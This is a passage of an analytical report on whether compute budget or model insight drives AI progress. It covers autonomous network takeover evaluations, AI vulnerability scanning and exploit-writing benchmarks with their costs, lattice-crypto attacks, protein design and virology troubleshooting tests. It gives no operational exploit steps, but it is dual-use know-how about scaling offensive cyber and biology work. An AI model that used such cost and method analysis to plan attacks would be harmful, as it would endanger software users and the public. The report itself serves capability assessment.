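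Results from a newer range suggest that even a few months of model progress can be enough. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took it over in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from earlier in the year, never did. AISI had disabled the safeguards, so refusals do not explain the difference. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took just over five hours and used about $50 of compute. No defenders were watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, so a real network could be considerably harder. But if Sol had at least as large a budget, the difference in results came from the better model.

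Within a generation of models, budget can matter more than the choice of model. Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points on Cybench from a larger budget, about twice the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash. An attacker can also increase the budget immediately but cannot use next year's model. The premise is therefore more useful for judging what someone could do with a particular model over the next few months than for predicting which tasks will become possible after the next release.

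## Finding and exploiting software flaws

An attacker with a real target has to choose which parts of a program to examine, recognise a flaw, rule out false alarms and build a working exploit. Budget may limit a model at one of these stages and insight at another.

### Fuzzing and the price of the next flaw

Companies used computation to find software flaws long before language models could read code. Their main method is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and records those that crash it. The tool doesn't understand the program, although many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and randomly change them further. Fuzzing is therefore close to pure search, yet Google had used it to find about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser by 2020. Google ran the fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines, which also tested other software.

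Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how results grow with computation, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. With 512 machines instead of one, the average time to expose a set of known flaws fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. But each additional new flaw found in the same amount of time required multiplying the number of machines, for example by two. Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of adding machines by rescaling the clock on recorded runs, which assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly.

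Their explanation resembles the one Schaeffer and colleagues later gave for repeated attempts by language models. If each input has a chance pᵢ of exposing flaw i, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Each term is pass@k for a single flaw, so the fuzzer will probably have found the flaws with pᵢ well above 1/n. Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 flaws whose chances of being found by one machine ranged from near certainty to about one in four billion, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each time the number of machines doubles, they find about 31 more flaws. Going from one machine to 1,000 uncovers about 310 more, and finding the next 310 takes a million machines. The law depends on this spread. If all the flaws were equally hard to find, most would turn up at about the same time.

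*UltraFuzz* (2020) reports an apparent exception, in which the speed of well-coordinated fuzzers grew more than in proportion to the number of machines. Such a speedup means the search needs fewer machines, but it need not change the shape of the curve. If n machines did the work of n², for example, the number of new flaws would still rise with the logarithm of n, but twice as steeply.

OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, shows the same slowdown. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), the first session found a bug in almost 36% of projects and the second in 20%, but fuzzing still found bugs in some projects after thousands of sessions.

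Insight affects how much computing fuzzing takes. Security researchers who responded to Böhme and Falk's results said that a better fuzzer was worth more than extra machines, and one estimated that smarter ways of generating inputs could cut the computing needed by orders of magnitude. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) reached a similar conclusion from a mathematical model. In its projections, simple fuzzers stop finding new flaws after a few months, while slower but more creative methods are still finding them ten years later.

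### Choosing where to look

Language models can read code, so they can look for flaws without waiting for a crash. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search widely used software for flaws. The team gave the model a program's source code in an isolated environment, with a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. To keep the runs from repeating each other, they assigned each one a different file. The model had first scored every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and the team started with the highest scores.

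The search was still large. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that antirez uses as an example came from about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

The model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, over several hundred runs that cost about $10,000. Years of heavy fuzzing had missed the flaw, probably because only a very unusual video file triggers it. The model could work out from the code what such a file would need to contain, whereas a fuzzer would have had to generate one by chance.

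Good targeting saves a lot of searching but misses some vulnerabilities. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated several ways of deciding which software changes deserve extra fuzzing. The most thorough method used about 680 sessions for each vulnerability it found, while the most selective used about 92 but found fewer vulnerabilities. An operator can therefore make up for poor targeting by searching everything, provided each search takes few resources and the later stages can handle the results.

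### Recognising a flaw in plain view

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, replied to Anthropic within days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Fort, argued that the system around a model matters more than the model. Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models a function from the FreeBSD operating system containing a 17-year-old flaw that was one of Anthropic's main examples. All eight found the flaw in a single response without tools. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

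The OpenBSD flaw was harder. GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully, and Kimi K2 explained most of it. The other six models missed at least one essential part, and one of them, Qwen3 32B, declared the code secure. GPT-OSS-120b's answer is evidence against antirez's view that a weaker model could run forever without understanding this flaw, although Fort reports only one response per model.

However, these tests left out the search for the flaw, which took Anthropic a thousand runs. The part of FreeBSD that AISLE later scanned has about 35,000 files, and Fort had already selected the right function in the right file. The models also learned from the prompt that the function handled data arriving over a network and that the sender controlled a particular length. Someone looking for an unknown flaw has none of this information. Fort acknowledges that the experiment did not test whether the models could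 search a whole codebase, but argues that a well-designed system would narrow the search for them.

A model could also pass by calling everything vulnerable. After Fort published the results, a reader, Chase Brower, reported that one of the models still found a vulnerability in the repaired function. Fort then gave six of the models both versions, three times each. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A warning from a typical model was therefore weak evidence that the flaw was there. Repaired code is a hard test because it closely resembles the flawed version, so the models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code.

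### Scanning the whole kernel

AISLE's next experiment restored the search step. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that sends every file to a cheap model, asks for possible flaws, and then has the model question each finding over several rounds. AISLE used GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's smallest model, to scan the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, in ten hours. This scan, a scan of the OpenBSD kernel, and the accompanying tests on six models cost less than $100 in total. That is less than a third of a cent per FreeBSD file, compared with up to $20 for an average Mythos Preview run on OpenBSD.

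The scan found real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and agreed to fix it, and the security team began investigating a memory error that was about 26 years old. This is good evidence that a large search with a weak model can find flaws that earlier reviewers missed.

Fort's test doesn't show that the full scan would have led AISLE to Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw. Fort ran the program only on the file that contained the flaw, and reasons that the result would be the same in a full scan because the program examines each file separately. The program would give the same warning, but AISLE might not have reviewed it. The full scan produced hundreds of candidates, and AISLE reviewed only the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Fort does not say where Anthropic's flaw would have ranked.

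When AISLE tried the program on vulnerabilities that its main system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the program reliably detected only a handful, and there were some that none of the models detected. Each of the six models found the 26-year-old FreeBSD error in at least two-thirds of its runs, but GPT-5.4-nano had originally discovered that error, so a small model was already known to be able to find it.

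At this stage, finding each flaw seems to require a certain amount of insight. A cheap model that reads all the code can find the flaws it is capable of recognizing, which evidently include many old ones, but a second reading will find far fewer new ones.

### Ruling out false alarms

A scanner that wrongly flagged just 1% of FreeBSD's kernel files would raise 350 false alarms, and a person could easily spend longer checking them than the model spent scanning. AISLE's rounds of questioning were meant to reduce this burden. Three models took part in both of Fort's tests on the FreeBSD flaw, with three runs on each version of the code:

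| Model | Found the flaw, one prompt | Cleared the repaired code, one prompt | Found the flaw, full program | Cleared the repaired code, full program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The full program stopped GPT-OSS-20b's false alarms, but both weaker models missed the real flaw more often. The questioning may not be the only reason, because the models also had to read a 1,653-line file instead of one function. With only three runs each, the numbers are also very uncertain.

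Automatic checks work much better where they exist. Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for memory errors, which the tool AddressSanitizer can detect when the program runs. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reported 112 bugs in Firefox with the help of such checks, and all were real. With a check this good, an operator can run as many searches as the budget allows without wasting anyone's time on false reports.

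Other flaws don't cause a crash. If a login page lets in somebody it should refuse, the program may run normally, and you can only spot the mistake if you understand what the page is supposed to do. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found many flaws of this kind, but that they couldn't confirm them with as much certainty as flaws that cause crashes. A crash also doesn't show how serious a bug is. Anthropic hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

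Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lay mostly at this stage. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 major organisations had risen to 262% above the 2025 average in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. We therefore can't tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from a bigger budget.

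The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. This could mean that the earlier tools were nearly as good, or that curl had few serious flaws left.

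Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it is good at writing exploits. When a model turns a suspected flaw into a working exploit, it proves that the flaw is real. Insight in writing exploits can therefore remove a bottleneck at the stage before it, separating real flaws from false alarms.

### Heelan's experiment

Buyers pay the highest prices for working exploits. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek reports that the top price brokers pay has risen from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million now. Vlcek, who also writes for AISLE, argues that AI has made only shallow flaws easy to find. If everyone uses the same public models, they will find the same flaws, and nobody will pay much for them. But the prices are weak evidence that discovery is still scarce, because brokers pay for the finished exploit as well as the flaws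 behind it.

The best evidence for search at this stage is Heelan's experiment of January 2026. Heelan's AI agent had discovered a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. Heelan then asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to exploit it in six scenarios with different goals and defences. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, or about $30 per run with Opus 4.5. Together, the agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

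Most of the challenges took less than an hour. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens, for about $50. Heelan was running four agents at once, so solving it cost about $150 in total.

Heelan calls a task "industrialised" when the number of tokens an organisation can use on it limits the results. Exploit writing meets both of Heelan's conditions because an agent can search without human help and software can reliably check the result.

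Heelan gives two caveats. The target was small, with about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. The agents also relied on known gaps in the defences instead of finding new ones, although they combined those gaps in new ways. Human exploit writers usually do the same, so this reflects how much insight the job requires more than a weakness of the models. Heelan wanted the experiment repeated on a much larger target, such as Chrome's engine, V8.

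### Harder targets, longer runs

Carlini and colleagues report that when Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the model turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. In another test, each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 never gained full control of a program, while Mythos Preview did so on ten fully updated targets.

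Two benchmarks published in May 2026 allow a better comparison. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) contains 898 real vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. An attempt counts as a success only if it uses the intended flaw. Each model first attempted the tasks with the standard defences off, then repeated the ones it had solved with the defences on. The last column below shows the expected cost per success, calculated from the paper's figures for the first round.

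| Model | Successes, defences off | Successes, defences on | Average cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | $3.40 | $436 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

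GPT-5.5 cost the most per attempt but the least per success. On Cybench, by contrast, DeepSeek's cheap model nearly matched GPT-5.5 by taking many more actions. The costs per success include attempts on flaws that nobody can exploit in this way. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark's designers estimate 60% to 70% of the flaws can be exploited this way.

Wang and colleagues then gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview six hours per flaw. Opus 4.6 had about 15 successes within the first half hour and almost none afterwards. Mythos Preview kept succeeding on more flaws well beyond two hours, with no clear plateau. In the longer runs, the models exploited about 49 flaws that no model had exploited in two hours, and Mythos Preview must account for nearly all of them. Some of these successes may have come from trying the flaw again rather than from the extra time.

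Opus 4.6 did about as much work as Mythos Preview in the two-hour test, averaging 286 calls to the model per task compared with 289. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, which may have helped, but probably not enough to explain ten times as many successes. Opus 4.7's low score was partly due to a lack of persistence. It often classified a flaw as unexploitable and stopped, and its attempts lasted 14 minutes on average.

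Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, ran something close to the test Heelan had asked for. They gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, with its normal defences on, and each model had three runs of 300 turns at each flaw. The models also received the developers' fix, which showed them where the flaw was, so the benchmark measures only what comes after finding it. The table shows, for some of the models, how many of the 41 flaws each one took to each stage in at least one run.

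| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | Reached memory outside the sandbox | Ran code of their choice | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

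The sandbox is a barrier that keeps a flaw in V8 from giving an attacker access to the rest of the program's memory. All eight publicly available models stalled at or before it on nearly every flaw. They stopped making progress with widely varying amounts of budget left, so the 300-turn limit does not seem to have caused most of their failures.

Lee and Brumley also prompted the models to keep going when they stalled or stopped early. The number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained some control rose from 13 to 22, so a lack of persistence had been limiting it at that stage. It still never ran its own code in this test, though it did so on one flaw when it used OpenAI's own agent software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives a later total of two. With the same prompts, the number of flaws Mythos Preview exploited fell from 18 to 16, although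 it exploited 21 different flaws across the two versions of the test.

Mythos Preview needed both insight and a long run. On the flaws it exploited, it usually had some control within 60 turns and finished between turns 110 and 200, so a test that stopped after 100 turns would have recorded almost no complete exploits. For one exploit, the model's contribution was to carry out an idea people had already had. According to Cheng and colleagues, Lee and another expert had discussed the plan but quickly dismissed it as too complex.

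Many attackers could afford this. Mythos Preview's 123 runs cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for such a flaw.

Epoch AI combined results from about 15 hacking benchmarks, including these two, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, so Epoch AI is more confident about this jump than about any improvement in finding flaws.

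Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to scan the Linux kernel several thousand times. It found a number of flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but could not turn any of them into a working remote exploit. Its only working kernel exploits required the attacker to already have an account on the machine, and they often combined two to four flaws. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken defences that mainly make an attack tedious, because a model can work through the tedious steps quickly. They expect defences that create a hard barrier to hold up better.

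These results support the weak form of the budget argument, in which a model needs enough insight before more spending helps. They also show how much the required insight depends on the target. GPT-5.2 had enough for QuickJS, where Heelan's budget became the limit, but GPT-5.5, a newer model from the same company, still didn't have enough for V8. Cheng and colleagues expected in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to 12 months. As that happens, budget should become the main limit on exploiting browsers too, at least for known flaws.

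## Scientific work, from checked proofs to laboratory troubleshooting

An agent that writes an exploit can run it and learn within minutes whether it works, so hacking fits the budget argument's first premise, that an agent can check its own attempts. In science, a check can take anywhere from seconds on a computer to weeks in a laboratory. Slow checks limit the number of attempts, however large the token budget.

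Suppose a team has 30 days and must finish checking each attempt before starting the next. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt works, for models whose attempts work 1%, 10% and 50% of the time.

| Time per attempt | Attempts in 30 days | Right 1% of the time | Right 10% of the time | Right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 43,200 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
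| One hour | 720 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| One day | 30 | 26% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| One week | 4 | 4% | 34% | 94% |

The weakest model does as well as the strongest when each attempt takes a minute, but the strongest is about 24 times as likely to succeed when each attempt takes a week. Slow checks therefore make insight more valuable. Running attempts in parallel reduces the strongest model's advantage. If the team can test 100 ideas in each weekly batch, the weakest model's chance of success rises from 4% to 98%.

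### What a proof checker checks

Even in mathematics, some answers are much easier to check than others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of unsolved problems chosen so that a program can test any proposed solution. Most research problems need a long argument instead, and OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such arguments are hard to verify without expert review.

Lean removes most of that difficulty, but somebody first has to translate the proof into its language. Models can now do this. After OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. That is slower than running an exploit, but much faster than months of human review.

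Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the problem mathematicians asked about. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself examined Anthropic's proof, which concerns Hilbert spaces, where angle is defined as well as length. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces, so a small error in the formal statement could have replaced the open problem with one already solved. The auditors rebuilt the proof, ran it through three separate checkers and confirmed that it was about Hilbert spaces.

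### Ten thousand agents, then one

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The open question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, and OpenAI's agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and took 88 hours. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent.

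OpenAI used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems it tried in this effort. The programmer Simon Willison calculated in a blog post that these would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives told reporters the cost was "millions of dollars", which is consistent with this estimate.

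OpenAI's staff did a lot to direct the agents, so this success may not be due to search alone. They had some groups try to prove that the flow stays smooth and others that it can break down. They also set the agents some easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others.

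The model was also significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a further trained version during the run. The success therefore had at least three causes: a new model, a huge budget and good decisions about where to spend it. We can't tell how much each contributed without a run that gave an older model the same budget and help.

People outside the company may also have contributed. OpenAI began the effort after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and a team that believes a problem is solvable has more reason to continue after failures. The rumour was about work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products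 helped improve its models, but cannot rule it out.

A month later, OpenAI published 372 more results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports the company's statement that almost all came from one agent responding to one prompt. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, refers readers to the Navier–Stokes page for information about the model, so this was apparently the same model or a close relative.

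*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to a model. Each result took about three hours of computation on average, which the paper very roughly estimates at one to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. About 63% of the 372 results fully solve their problem, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems posed. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. That is hundreds of times less than Navier–Stokes cost, so this model had enough insight to solve many open problems without an enormous search on any one of them.

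OpenAI was still searching, but across problems, like the attacker who will accept any victim. It did not use its standard procedure for one of the most important results, which rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might have been. Leech and colleagues infer that this result took far more than three hours.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the unsolved problems a larger budget would have solved. The company published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. Its August announcement of ten other solutions left a similar gap. Willison (2026) understood that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each, and noted that it had not said how many problems it spent that much on without solving them. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes wording that could instead mean $2,000 for all ten. Either way, the expected cost per success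 depends on the failures, which OpenAI did not report.

Some of the insight in the October results consisted of knowing a technique and seeing where else it would work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's solutions to two problems both used it. Sauer says the problems "could not be farther apart" and calls the solutions "deeply creative". Stored knowledge let the model try a likely technique early, as in Ptacek's argument about hacking, but in fields where human specialists might not have thought of it.

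### Why a short proof may need a long search

In December 2026, an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. An operator is a rule that sends each point in the space to a point in the space. The model constructed an operator that does not map any such part into itself. The solution takes five pages, according to the headline of a Russian news report, *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026).

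A proof's length mostly affects how long it takes to read, so five pages don't show pure insight, even beside 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens. How hard a proof is to find depends on how likely the model is to think of each step. Suppose a short proof has five surprising steps, and the model would choose each of them once in 100 tries. It would get all five right once in 10 billion attempts. If a longer proof had 5,000 routine steps and the model got each one right 99.99% of the time, about 61% of its attempts would succeed, so the longer proof would be far easier to find.

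If the model had a way to check each step, as in the earlier ten-step task, it would need far fewer tries, but a finished proof does not show whether it had one. The five pages and the machine check also do not show how many attempts failed first. Judging whether the model found the proof by insight or search would require the full record of attempts, including failed runs and ideas discarded in its written reasoning.

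Page counts also depend on what the writer leaves out. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November in four pages, released with a formal proof of 17 million lines of Lean. The length of a formal proof is no better than a page count as evidence of a long search, since much of the proof may spell out routine steps.

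### Are the models only finding counterexamples?

If AI solved mathematical problems mainly through brute force, one might expect it to do best at finding counterexamples. A program can disprove a statement about every object of some type by testing objects until it finds an exception, but proving the statement requires an argument that covers them all.

The most famous early results fitted this idea. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (August 2026) observed that almost all of the best-known problems AI had solved were settled by counterexamples. AI has since solved Navier–Stokes and the invariant subspace problem in the same way, by constructing objects that many people doubted could exist.

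In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) examined the 300 open problems that papers mention most often. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. The early pattern therefore seems to have come from looking at a few famous cases.

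This is good evidence against the idea that AI mathematics consists of trying examples until one works. It is weaker evidence about search in general, because a model can also find a proof by trying thousands of arguments. Some counterexamples are also hard to test. A program can check a proposed matrix with arithmetic, but confirming that an operator on an infinite-dimensional space has no invariant subspace requires a proof.

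The classification is also not always clear. Gowers cites Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Logically, the theorem says that there is some number beyond which this always holds, so its proof could count as producing an example of such a number. No mathematician would describe it that way, because all the difficulty lies in the argument about large numbers. Two people counting counterexamples could therefore get somewhat different totals.

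### When the theorem is an attack

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. All the proofs passed a check in Lean.

The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in time that grows much more slowly than exponentially with problem size. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but expects it to improve.

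This kind of work fits the first premise better than almost any intrusion. An attacker can look for a weakness in an encryption method entirely offline, without the owners of the encrypted data noticing, although defenders could run the same search.

Operators already push models to keep looking after the easy discoveries. Willison describes how Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens in the summer of 2026 when it used Mythos Preview to find cryptographic weaknesses. In one prompt, Anthropic told the model that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit", so some of the persistence came from the person writing the prompt. The model still had to find something new each time, so the result also depended on its insight.

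### Proteins that have to bind

Designers can use a computer to predict whether a new protein will stick to its target, but they need a laboratory, not a proof checker, to confirm it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code, which usually requires specialised biology models.

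凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two rounds of laboratory tests. In the first, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target.

If each design has the same 10.9% chance of success, testing 26 of them gives about a 95% chance of at least one success. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, and at that rate 15 designs would give about the same chance. The comparison is rough because the two tests may not have been equally hard. But a less accurate designer can be as likely to produce at least one success if it tests more candidates and the laboratory can handle the larger batch.

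Protein designers can search this way because they can run the tests in parallel. A batch of 26 takes more material than a batch of 15 but need not take much more time. Designers can also use computer predictions to discard most poor candidates before paying for laboratory tests. These predictions work like an unreliable verifier. They take little enough compute to run on every candidate, but they are wrong often enough that someone has to test the remaining candidates in the laboratory.

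Success rates were much higher in the second round, where the models started from antibodies that already worked. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments from five therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) still bound. A known starting point leaves fewer things to get right, just as a hint about where to look shortens the search for a software flaw.

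Better models may reduce the number of designs that need testing. On MotifBench, a computer test of how well a design fits a required structure, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The test does not show how many more of the newest model's designs would bind in a laboratory.

### Troubleshooting on paper

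Laboratory experiments often fail for reasons that nobody has written down. An experienced scientist looks at the result, guesses what went wrong and repeats the experiment with a change, which can take days and use up expensive materials. This work belongs in the bottom row of the first table, where the quality of each guess matters most.

Evaluators have mostly tested the guess on its own. The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues introduced in 2025. SecureBio, a research organisation, describes it as 322 questions, some with images, on the practical knowledge needed in a virology laboratory, with a focus on troubleshooting. Experts who answered questions in their own specialities, with internet access, scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

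OpenAI has run similar tests on its own models. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, on which every model tested beat the human average of 40%. The company also removed the answer options from 108 multiple-choice questions about common laboratory procedures. Each question describes a procedure with a serious error and its result, and asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience set the baseline. Every model scored below both the median expert (42%) and the experts' consensus answers (54%).

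The models of August 2025 therefore did better than experts on one set of troubleshooting questions and worse on another. Models have improved since. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that in 2026 a version of Sol close to the one OpenAI released scored higher than any previously tested model on three of SecureBio's four biology knowledge benchmarks.

In all these tests, the model answers without seeing what would happen if somebody followed its advice, so they measure insight far more than persistence. They are therefore more relevant to slow laboratory work than a similar quiz would be to hacking, where a model can recover from a bad guess within minutes. But they don't test whether the model would make good use of a failed experiment, or whether a beginner could carry out its suggestions.

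More tokens may not help much with the guess either. AISI suggests the gains from extra compute may be weaker where feedback is "absent, delayed, or noisy", and HealthBench's early plateau fits that. Laboratory feedback is often delayed and noisy. Suppose a model's suggestion has a 60% chance of being right, and a beginner carries out a correct suggestion successfully only half the time. If the experiment fails, there is still a 43% chance the suggestion was right. The beginner has learned very little from a week's work, and can't be sure whether to try something else or repeat the experiment more carefully.

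### Novices in the laboratory

Trials with people show how much of a model's knowledge they can use in the laboratory. The gains are largest on tasks that end with a written answer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that novices with a model were nearly five times as likely to write a feasible plan for difficult laboratory work as novices with only the internet. It also says that the best models were up to 90% better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting.

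*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similar effect on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Novices with access to models, who had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. But the models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so novices were not using the models' full abilities even on tasks that involved no laboratory work.

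The gains were much smaller when novices had to do the experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, they attempted five laboratory tasks, some of which together formed a longer piece of work. Only four of the 77 novices in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) completed that longer work.

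With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The other results slightly favoured AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was on a basic task, which 68.8% of the AI group completed, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with a slight disadvantage, no effect or a large benefit. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones might help more.

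In this setting, most of the persistence has to come from the person. A model can keep suggesting next steps at any hour, but the novice has to do the work, notice what happened, report it accurately and be willing to repeat something that has already failed. The laboratory has to supply the time and materials. Raising the model's budget from one million tokens to 100 million doesn't remove any of these requirements.

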